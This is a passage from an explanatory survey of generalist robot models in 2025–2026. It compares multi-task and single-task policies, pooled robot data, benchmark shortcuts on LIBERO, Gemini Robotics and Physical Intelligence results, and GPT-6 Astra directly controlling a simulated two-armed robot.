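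| 16 known tasks, simulation, changed conditions | Better on 4, worse on 2 | Better on 10, worse on 1 |
| Known tasks on real robots, 8 combinations of task and condition | Better on 0, worse on 3 | Better on 4, worse on 0 |
| 5 new, complex tasks on real robots | Not compared | Better on 2, worse on 0 |

Multi-task training therefore helped most when conditions changed, which is when a factory or household would need it. The fine-tuned copy clearly lost on only one of the familiar simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down. In 89 of 200 attempts at that task, the robot never left its starting position.

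The new tasks included coring and slicing an apple, fitting a rotor to a bicycle, and setting a breakfast table. The team did not expect the generalist to manage these without fine-tuning, so it tested only the fine-tuned copies. On a measure that gives partial credit, these copies beat the single-task policies on four of the five tasks.

The fine-tuned generalist policies also needed far fewer demonstrations. In setting a breakfast table, one fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got significantly further than a single-task policy trained on all of them, which never finished the task. In simulation, the fine-tuned policies matched the single-task ones with less than 30% of the data. Pretraining on more tasks improved these results, but the team suggests that a smaller pretraining set may be enough when a new task has plenty of demonstrations.

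After the tests, the team discovered a coding error that had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. In a smaller check in simulation, a generalist trained without the error did about as well as the original under familiar conditions and better under changed ones, so the main results may slightly understate the generalist's ability. The statistics also apply only to the particular trained networks that the team tested, so they don't account for chance differences between training runs.

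This study gives a company with a new assembly job good reason to start from a generalist policy instead of training one from scratch. The case for using the generalist unchanged is much weaker, because it never significantly beat a single-task policy on real robots.

### One model for four benchmarks

Ye and colleagues tested a generalist model without fine-tuning it for particular benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of StarVLA-α, a VLA built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, on each of four simulated benchmarks, then trained a single model on all four together. Even the separate copies are fairly general, since one of them covers 24 humanoid tasks, so the experiment compares a broad generalist with narrower ones and includes no single-task policies.

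| Benchmark | Separate copies | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (one arm) | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| SimplerEnv (WidowX arm) | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| SimplerEnv (Google robot, two test versions) | 70.2%, 76.0% | 69.8%, 74.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms, two test versions) | 88.2%, 88.3% | 88.7%, 87.8% |
| RoboCasa-GR1 (humanoid) | 53.8% | 57.3% |

(The paper gives 98.8% as the separate LIBERO average, but its four component scores average 97.9%.)

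Joint training barely lowered scores, and the humanoid score rose by 3.5 points. Transfer may not explain the whole gain, because the joint training run was larger, and Ye and colleagues prefer the separate copies for comparisons at similar computing budgets. Increasing the underlying model from two to four billion parameters improved the joint model's scores by 18.1% on the WidowX tasks and 6.6% on the humanoid tasks. Going to eight billion added less than 1%, so capacity doesn't seem to limit the joint model beyond four billion parameters.

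The robots take different numbers of commands, so Ye and colleagues padded every action with zeros to a length of 32 numbers. Padding worked at least as well as designs with separate outputs for each robot. On the humanoid tasks, it scored 57.3%, compared with 53.5% for a network with a separate output layer for each robot body.

One set of weights could therefore replace four without lowering the success rate. But the four simulators look quite different, so a network can easily recognise which robot and benchmark it has been given. Oliver Sourbut made the same objection to Gato's results.

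Success rates were also much lower on physical robots. On 11 tasks with a real arm, a generalist StarVLA-α succeeded in 33.6% of its attempts and π0.5 in 12.7%. StarVLA-α put a cup on a coaster every time but never folded a dishcloth successfully.

### When data from other robots helps

Generalist policies are often trained on data from many kinds of robot. The best-known collection is Open X-Embodiment (2023), for which many laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Studies from 2026 differ on how useful such data is.

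In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same VLA on progressively broader data mixes and fine-tuned each version on two simulated benchmarks. Each fine-tuned model handled all the tasks in its benchmark, so this study also tested multi-task policies.

| Pretraining data | LIBERO, 5 demonstrations per task | RoboCasa, 50 demonstrations per task |
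|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 81.9% | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 86.4% | 54.7% |
| Plus real recordings from other robots | 84.0% | 48.8% |
| Plus simulated recordings | 83.7% | 49.6% |
| Plus recordings of joint commands | 84.5% | 50.0% |

Pretraining on any of the mixes worked better than no robot pretraining, but the narrowest mix worked best. Wang and colleagues attribute this to interference between dissimilar robots. Another possible cause is that the broader mixes left less training time for the Open X-Embodiment data that had helped most. The standard pretraining run covers about 61 million examples (240,000 steps of 256), while the full mix contains about 180 million, so this would have happened if every mix had the same length of run. On a real arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks and operators who didn't know which model was running, all the pretrained versions again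 beat the one without pretraining. Adding simulated recordings lowered the scores on three of the four tasks.

How developers describe a movement also affects whether data from one robot helps another. Suppose T₀ is the gripper's position and orientation at the start of an action chunk, and Tₖ is the target k steps later. Wang and colleagues recommend training on

T₀⁻¹Tₖ,

which expresses the target from the gripper's point of view. "Ten centimetres forward from the gripper" means the same thing wherever the robot's base stands, but "ten centimetres along the room's x-axis" does not. With gripper-centred movements, pretraining on the full mix raised the LIBERO score by 2.6 points. With room-centred ones, it lowered the score by 0.9 points. The real-robot tests showed no significant difference between the two.

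Ye and colleagues found that pretraining on Open X-Embodiment data cut StarVLA-α's humanoid score from 53.8% to 27.8%, even with 1,000 demonstrations for each task. On the two-armed benchmark with only 50 demonstrations per task, it cut the score from 50.3% to 30.2%, while pretraining on simulated data from similar robots raised it to 63.6%. With far more data from the two-armed tasks themselves, scores were between 83.6% and 88.8% across the different kinds of pretraining. The results may differ from those of Wang and colleagues and the Toyota team partly because those two groups converted different robots' movements to a common format, whereas Ye and colleagues deliberately kept data processing to a minimum.

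*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Toyota, supports pooling data. The team trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Adding 1,150 hours of Open X-Embodiment recordings to 523 hours from Toyota's own robots made no significant difference on tasks in the training data, but it helped with changed conditions, new tasks and spoken-style instructions such as "pick up the writing tool". The gains were largest when the model trained first on data from the other robots and then only on data from Toyota's. Images with text, along with written descriptions of robot recordings and videos of people, helped even more.

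When trained on all the useful kinds of data combined, the policy succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at eight new simulated tasks, with 50 attempts per task and no fine-tuning. The tasks involved familiar objects and surroundings. For example, a policy that had learned to put object A on C and object B on D might have to put A on D. No collection of existing single-task policies can do this.

These results resemble those of RT-2, which did no better than the much smaller RT-1 on familiar tasks but far better on unfamiliar ones. Broad training is most useful when a task is new or its data is scarce. For a familiar task with thousands of demonstrations, a policy trained on that task alone may do just as well.

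### Why a LIBERO score of 97% can mislead

Several VLAs, including π0.5, now average about 97% on LIBERO, which suggests that they can reliably follow many different instructions. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a VLA with only camera images as input and no instructions.

| LIBERO group | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
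| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The policy without instructions would still average 71.4%. In the first three groups, each scene goes with one task, so the policy can work out what to do from the objects on the table. In the Goal group, several tasks share the same bowls, stove and drawer, so the policy can't tell from a picture whether the bowl belongs in the drawer or on the stove. Its 9.8% in that group is about what it would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

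Lian and colleagues express the problem in terms of information. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the action and the instruction can share, beyond what the scene already reveals, has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once the scene v is known. For ten equally likely tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If every scene has only one task, it is zero, and the policy can learn to imitate the demonstrations without using the instruction. Many robot datasets are close to this case, because operators repeat one task in a fixed scene before moving on to the next.

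The shortcut also works outside LIBERO. On 24 humanoid tasks from RoboCasa, the policy without instructions scored 44.6%, and the one with instructions scored 47.8%. StarVLA-α gained most clearly from joint training on this kind of humanoid benchmark, so that gain may have little to do with following instructions. When Lian and colleagues trained on real-robot recordings and tested in a simulator that looked different, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded.

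VLAs trained with instructions can fail in a similar way. π0.5, for example, averaged 11% when Xu and colleagues tested it with moved objects or different targets.

To discourage the shortcut, Lian and colleagues trained their policy with two branches at once. One predicts the action before it receives the instruction, while the other receives the instruction first. An extra training objective rewards internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does. Only the second branch runs on the robot, so the method doesn't slow the robot down. In the SimplerEnv simulator, with 480 trials per task, the method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

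A policy that selects its task based on its surroundings is effectively a set of single-task policies stored in one network. This could work in a factory where every station looks different and has one job. It is harder at a kitchen counter, where the same cups and plates may need washing, stacking or putting away.

Real-robot tests avoid some of these problems, but most are small. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that evaluations usually have fewer than 15 attempts per task. Even with 15 attempts each, two policies that both succeed 70% of the time would differ by three or more successes in nearly a third of tests. So few attempts also can't cover many camera angles and starting positions, which usually affect generalist policies more than lighting or background does.

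Liao and colleagues made 2,331 real attempts at three tasks while varying the camera, table height and object position. They then used a statistical model to choose the most informative setup for each new attempt. With a budget of 100 attempts, this typically saved 20 to 40 attempts compared with choosing setups at random.

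## What can the robot models of the leading labs do now?

By November 2026, the best robot models could sort car parts on a factory line, make espresso, fold laundry and walk a humanoid across a room to put a watering can on a shelf. They succeeded in between a third and nearly all of their attempts, depending on the task, and several of the best results came after extra training on one job. Most of these figures come from the companies that built the models, chiefly Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence.

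### Gemini Robotics from the tabletop to the whole body

On 12 March, Google DeepMind (2025) announced two robot models based on its general model Gemini 2.0: Gemini Robotics, a VLA, and Gemini Robotics-ER, an embodied-reasoning model. Gemini Robotics-ER locates objects, judges how to grasp them and plans, but leaves the movement to other software. When it handled every step from interpreting the camera image to writing the control code, it succeeded two to three times as often as Gemini 2.0.

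Google tested the VLA on 20 tasks from the model's training data, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them without further training. For six longer tasks, such as folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, Google trained the model further on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each, after which it succeeded 79% of the time on average. The first model's most striking results therefore relied on a lot of task-specific data.

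The next version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, followed on 25 September. Its embodied-reasoning model now directs the VLA (Google DeepMind, 2025). If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish by the local rules, for instance, the reasoning model looks up the rules online, decides what goes where and gives the VLA one step at a time. Google also reported that a pair of Franka arms and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, could do tasks it had taught only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed tabletop robot.

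Google graded version 1.5 on its progress through each task, so partly finished tasks earned partial credit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports scores of 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.70 on new tasks. The model scored only 0.54 when it had to adapt its movements. RT-2 had similar trouble with new motions in 2023.

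Gemini Robotics 2 came out on 30 July 2026. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but this one also makes it walk, crouch and reach. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the humanoid Apollo 2 picking up a watering can from a table, walking to some shelves and putting it in a bin at the bottom. Carolina Parada, who leads the robotics team, concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

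Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates from Google's charts. Google used the same model weights for all three setups.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | From a table | 68.4% |
| | From the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
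| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Assembling sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | General pick-and-place | 74.2% |

These results are good evidence that one network can control quite different bodies. They are weaker evidence that it can replace specialists, because the charts don't compare it with any single-task policy. The samples may also be small, since all five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If so, the 36% success rate for screwing in a bulb is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 57%.

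### A smaller model on unfamiliar robots

On the same day, Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Parada writes that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Training from scratch would take much more data, but the adapted policy is far from reliable.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) shows how success on two new robots rose as the amount of training data per task increased:

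| New robot | On-Device 1, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

The second version evidently reuses more of what it learned on other robots, since it performs much better with the same amount of new data. It still failed nearly half the time on the SO101, even with the most data that Google tried. Google also lists tasks unlike its training data and robots with many joints as limits of this model. Apollo's 22-joint hands therefore use a different model from the one that adapts to new robots with so little data.

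### What improved in Gemini Robotics 2.5

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the current version on 10 November. Google evaluated it on more than 200 real-world tasks in the laboratory and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. It also reported movements 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as a 100% gain.

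Results for individual tasks give a better idea of what the model can do. These come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese press report on the announcement:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a black toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
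| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Five of the seven tasks start from zero, where a relative gain has no meaning, so the range of 30% to 100% must come from averages over many other tasks. The seven are probably not typical of the 200. In Google's July charts, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded 32% of the time on a dustpan task, but the earlier model in the November comparison never swept rubbish into a dustpan. The robot, the exact task or the earlier model must have been different, so the November gains can't be added to the July figures.

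Soft objects remain difficult. A robot that fails to fold trousers three times out of five is not ready to do laundry, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, goes too far in advertising "human-level dexterity". The page gives no measurements to support the phrase, and in July Parada had said the team was still working towards human-level dexterity.

Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon helped to train the new VLA. It builds a simulated copy of a real scene from pictures and generates thousands of variations for practice. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts, suggests causes and tests possible fixes. This may make each new skill easier to teach, although Google still combines the simulated practice with human demonstrations.

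### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

The result closest to ordinary paid work comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of a bin of loose parts and put them in designated containers. The cars on a line need different parts, so the robot had to pick the brackets in the order the line would use them. The embodied-reasoning model tracked progress through the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

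Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training (further training for this job) and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. The factory therefore used a generalist model adapted to one task. Apptronik hasn't published a figure for the robot's performance before post-training, so it's unclear how much of the 96% came from the general model.

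The general model may also have learned from similar work beforehand. Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot, opens Robot Park data collection* reports that Apptronik collects training data for Gemini Robotics at its own centre in Austin, at Google DeepMind and at customers' sites, including Mercedes-Benz. Some of the recordings come from people steering the robots remotely. It is unclear whether any of the recordings showed these brackets.

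凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line was running. The press accounts also omit the hours of operation, the number of human interventions and any comparison with workers.

Each of these omissions makes the 96% harder to judge. If it stands for 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, while 960 in 1,000 would put it between about 95% and 97%. If the robot places 96% of individual brackets correctly, and mistakes are independent, it will fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time. It is much more accurate if the 96% refers to whole containers. Speed matters too, because a robot that needs a minute per bracket might be too slow to be useful to a factory even if it succeeds nearly every time.

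The pilot took place on working production lines, a harder setting than a laboratory, but all parties still treat it as a proof of concept. Car factories have long had other ways to sort parts, and Mercedes-Benz would need to compare the generalist robot with them on both cost and accuracy before calling it a replacement.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on household work. In April 2025, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues) tested a wheeled, two-armed robot in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, items in drawers and laundry in a basket. Its scores included partial credit for tasks it did not finish.

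The robot needed surprisingly little data from mobile robots doing household tasks, which made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest included recordings from other robots and laboratories, and images and text from the web. The team collected about 400 hours of mobile-robot data in roughly a hundred homes. In a separate test, a model trained in roughly a hundred places did about as well as one also trained in the test locations.

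This shows transfer to new places more than to new tasks. A buyer wouldn't have to record demonstrations in their own kitchen, but Physical Intelligence had already recorded people steering robots through the same chores in many other kitchens.

### How π*0.6 learns from its own attempts

Demonstrations show a robot what to do, but they don't include the mistakes it makes when it works alone. To address this, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning on real robots to train π*0.6, which it released on 17 November 2025. The method, RECAP, combines recordings of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and attempts in which a person took over to correct it.

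A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. Every time step costs one point, and failure brings a large extra penalty. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total score from any moment onwards. For an attempt that is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The software then calculates an advantage for each action:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

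Here r is the score for each step and o is what the robot observes. The advantage measures how much better the robot did over the next N steps than the value function predicted.

Suppose a robot is folding a box and V is −300, a prediction that the robot needs 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, V is −230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot had fumbled with a flap and V were still −300 after those 50 steps, the advantage would be −50.

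The software labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. In slightly simplified form, training minimises

L = −log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ),

where ℓ is the instruction, I is the label and α sets how much the labelled examples count. The first term is ordinary imitation, and the second teaches the network how good and bad actions differ. When the robot is working, the software sets the label to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that previously went better than expected. The robot can then collect new attempts for another round.

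The multi-game Atari network from 2022 used a similar idea to get high returns. Labelling suits large VLAs because training is still a form of imitation. It also avoids the need to calculate the exact probability of an action, which many reinforcement learning methods require but flow matching makes hard.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence also ran longer demonstrations, in which one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are useful evidence of endurance, which few robotics companies publish. The method still needs people to judge attempts and step in, and the robots ran specialized versions of the general model, each with extra training for one task.

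### One π0.7 against several specialists

π0.7, from April 2026, is an attempt to do without those separate copies. Physical Intelligence admits that, even for skills that a general robot model has already practised, fine-tuning on the skill typically gives the best results. It argues that a true generalist should perform them all "out of the box" and recombine them for new tasks, and it claims only "initial signs" of this for π0.7.

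According to The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included*, a single π0.7 model matched the π*0.6 specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Physical Intelligence says it was also about as fast. This goes further than the Toyota experiments, where the generalist needed fine-tuning to beat single-task policies on real robots. The π*0.6 specialists were also strong, having improved through practice on their own tasks. But Physical Intelligence built and tested both the generalist and the specialists, and three tasks are a small part of what a generalist should be able to do.

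Part of the explanation may be that π0.7 can learn from poor data. Its developers keep slow demonstrations and failed attempts and label them as such, which extends the labelling idea in π*0.6. The network can then learn from these recordings without imitating their flaws.

*π0.7* (2026) also describes transfer between robot bodies. In one test, a pair of UR5e industrial arms folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data for that robot. Experienced operators did about as well when they steered the same arms and grippers by remote control, and they too were folding with them for the first time. The network had already learned to fold on other robots, and it applied that skill to the unfamiliar arms without new training.

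A person can talk π0.7 through a task it hasn't learned, with steps such as opening a door or pressing a button on a kitchen appliance. Developers can then use these sessions to train a separate high-level policy that gives the instructions by itself. This still requires task-specific data, but giving instructions takes much less effort than recording hundreds of demonstrations with a remote-controlled arm. The method works only if the model has already learned the movements that the instructions call for.

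### Tests by outsiders

Physical Intelligence has released the weights of π0.5, so other laboratories can run it, and their results are much worse than the company's own. In real-robot tests by Xu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, π0.5 failed more often than it succeeded. Both groups were comparing it with their own models, so they had no particular reason to maximize its performance, and neither used the household robot it was built for. The low scores still suggest that its success in new homes doesn't automatically carry over to tabletop tests in other laboratories.

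Google's VLAs are harder for outsiders to test because versions 2 and 2.5 are available only to selected partners, though anyone can try the embodied-reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google AI Studio. Humanoid.guide noted that the July release included no independent test results or count of robots in use, and questioned whether Apollo's whole-body control would work at a useful speed outside prepared demonstrations.

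## Can an off-the-shelf language model control a robot?

A general-purpose language model can now control a robot arm well enough to finish simple jobs, but it often takes most of an hour on each. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 42 tasks of a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts. DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, scored 19.34%. In this arrangement, which they call "LLM as policy", the language model chooses every motion target itself, with no learned controller beneath it and no fine-tuning for the test.

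Earlier language models had done badly at this. Zhang and colleagues mention an attempt by Kwon, Di Palo and Johns, who had GPT-4 write out whole gripper paths for 30 tasks but needed separate vision networks to find the objects. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) gave several language models control of various bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. On the LIBERO tasks, the models got further through the steps than their predecessors, but none completed more than 5.5% of the tasks.

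### How Astra moves the arms

RoboDojo simulates a robot with two arms. Its tasks fall into five groups: Generalization, Precision, Long-Horizon, Memory and Open. The Open tasks are open-ended jobs specified in words or pictures. Each task gets 50 attempts, and the main score is the average of the five groups' success rates.

The harness (the prompts, tools, action commands and step limits through which a language model operates a robot) works in turns. On each turn, Astra receives three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also receives the position of both grippers, the joint angles and how far the last movement missed its target. It replies with a command that can set any of 14 numbers, seven for each gripper: three coordinates, three angles and an opening. For instance, setting only the right gripper's height to 0.89 metres moves that gripper up or down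 and leaves everything else where it was.

Ordinary software then checks whether the arm can reach the target, works out the joint angles and carries out the movement. If the arm can't reach the target, the robot stays still and Astra receives an error message. Otherwise, the simulator sends new images and the next turn begins. An attempt ends when the task succeeds, Astra gives up, Astra has used 100 turns, or the robot reaches the benchmark's movement limit.

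The harness provides no depth measurements or object positions, so Astra has to estimate where things are from the images. The harness keeps all earlier text but only the two latest sets of images, which is a handicap in tasks that test memory.

Astra also had information that the leaderboard policies did not. Its prompt included a description of each task from RoboDojo's wiki and the stages at which the benchmark awards credit. For one pick-up task, this text specifies that the object must rise at least 10 cm, and in one recorded attempt Astra noted that it would lift the scissors higher than that. Zhang and colleagues took the policies' scores from the leaderboard and did not rerun the policies with the same text, so Astra and the policies were not tested under quite the same conditions.

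The harness alone can't explain Astra's score. With the same tools, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of 2,100 attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of 420 attempts.

### Good at choosing, poor at inserting

The 3-point lead over DM0.5 hides much larger differences between the groups:

| Group | Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (12 tasks) | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
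| Precision (8) | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long-Horizon (8) | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory (6) | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open (8) | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Astra ranks first only because of the Open group of tasks. Without that group, DM0.5 would have led with about 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations for the Open tasks, so they come closest to testing whether a system can do new tasks without new training, and the trained policies almost always fail them. Astra looks much weaker when judged on whether it can match specialists.

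Individual tasks differ even more:

| Task | Astra | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block (push_T) | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack (insert_tubes) | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Make a kong, a set of four tiles in mahjong | 0.0% | 90.0% |

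Astra does well when the hard part is working out what to do and the movement can be fairly rough. Knowing what to do helps it little when the task also needs precise control. In the mahjong task, Astra picked out the right tile to match its opponent's play in at least one attempt, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. In the tower task, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

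Zhang and colleagues caution that these failures may not all come from the model. A harness that moves the gripper from one target to the next may not allow some movements that need continuous contact, and the lack of depth measurements may limit precision.

Astra's main advantage in execution is that it can detect when a movement has gone wrong and try another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight pick-up scenes that Astra could normally solve. It still solved all eight with the camera images upside down, six with the images mirrored, and three when the software added a random error averaging 10 cm to every movement. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it solved four, and in one of these it noted that it had confused forwards and backwards. The limits listed for the movement tool also changed sign in that test, which gave Astra a hint about the reversal. Nobody ran a trained policy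 under the same conditions, so the test doesn't establish that language models recover better than trained policies.

### Why Astra's score ranges from 10% to 82%

Two papers from October 2026 report quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. One is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, from a group that calls itself the Joint Research Team. The other is by Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. The figures below all come from Astra controlling the robot without a learned controller:

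| Study | Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No demonstrations | 22.48% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | No demonstrations, one gripper target per decision | 15.56% |
| | The same, with joint angles in place of gripper targets | 9.72% |
| | The same, with one to four gripper targets per decision, as Astra prefers | 20.00% |
| | Demonstrations, standard step limit | 27.6% |
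| | Demonstrations, ten times the step limit | 81.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Demonstrations and camera parameters | 26.92% |

The action format explains some of the spread. A gripper target such as "5 cm to the left" corresponds to something visible in an image, but to command joint angles, Astra has to do geometry that ordinary software would do exactly. Making Astra always plan four movements at once, instead of one, cut the success rate from 15.56% to 11.39% and the number of tokens by more than 80%. Letting it choose how far ahead to plan gave a higher score with less than half the tokens of the one-at-a-time version.

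The 15.56% doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' 22.48%. All five scores in the action-format comparison are consistent with three attempts per task, or 126 in total. If so, chance alone could move each score by about six points in either direction. The first study's descriptions of tasks and scoring may also have raised its score.

Step limits matter far more. RoboDojo allows 200 to 1,900 control steps, or 8 to 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task. The Joint Research Team tested Astra in 210 attempts, five per task, and it succeeded in 58 within the standard limit. When the team let the unfinished attempts continue for up to ten times the limit, without resetting the scene, the total rose to 172.

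The extra time helped most on tasks where Astra could keep correcting its mistakes. Successes rose from zero to four in five attempts both at hanging up mugs and at sweeping blocks. Pouring liquid into a cup stayed at three in five, since a spill can't be undone. Extra time can also lead Astra to undo finished work. In one attempt, it had put away a laptop and hung headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off.

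The 81.9% success rate therefore isn't comparable with DM0.5's 19.34%. The rival policies' published scores come from the standard limit, and some might also improve with ten times as long. By 12 October, Astra had lost its lead under the standard limit to another robot model, Awomo-0.5, which reached 29.6%, slightly more than Astra did with demonstrations.

### Demonstrations that help and demonstrations that hurt

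Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra a demonstration lowered its success rate. They compared 340 pairs of attempts with identical tasks and layouts. Astra succeeded in 22.9% of attempts without a demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from one successful attempt, and 12.9% with a prose description of that attempt. The drop with images could be chance, since 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. With the prose description, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, which is unlikely to be chance.

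Demonstrations mostly helped in the October papers. Their effect seems to depend on what Astra gets from them. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single example, recorded with the objects in different positions, and suspect it may have copied movements that didn't fit the new scene. The Joint Research Team instead gave it ten demonstrations per task and a preparation phase before the test. Astra studied the demonstrations and wrote notes, reference movements, recovery procedures and small Python programs, which it could consult during each attempt. The Open tasks have no demonstrations, so Astra prepared for them using recordings from the other task groups. Even with the extended limit, its success rate was lowest on the Open tasks.

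Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds of demonstration on five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, making 50 attempts with each kind. Astra succeeded 64% of the time with no demonstration and 46% with only the first and last images of one. Step-by-step written instructions raised the rate to 78%, and instructions, images and recorded movements together raised it to 86%. In one task, a microwave door blocked Astra's attempts to grasp a mug from above until Astra learned another angle from the recorded movements.

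Astra's success also depended on what it could sense. On four tasks with 40 attempts per condition, it succeeded 47.5% of the time with images alone, 60% when it also knew the cameras' positions and lens properties, and 67.5% with a full depth map. Touch made a bigger difference. On five tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, Astra succeeded in 14% of 100 attempts with images alone. Adding pictures from the touch sensors raised this to 30%, while adding the same sensors' force readings as text raised it to 50%. Language models apparently do better when the harness gives them physical quantities as words and numbers than when it gives them more pictures.

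Astra was off the shelf in the sense that its weights stayed the same throughout, but somebody had to choose the action format, the sensors and the background material. Those choices changed the score by more than the gap between most of the policies on the leaderboard.

### Beyond RoboDojo

Astra's results on other benchmarks show the same contrast between choosing actions flexibly and making difficult movements. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters LIBERO's tasks so that a policy can't succeed by repeating what it remembers, π0.5 scored only 1% to 2% on one set of tasks and 8% to 38% on the other. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra completed 98.25% of 800 attempts within the standard limits. Astra had notes from earlier practice on related tasks and a tool that turned a point in an image into a position in the room. On RoboLab, which provides no training data to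 prepare from, Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time, against 42.9% for the best published result.

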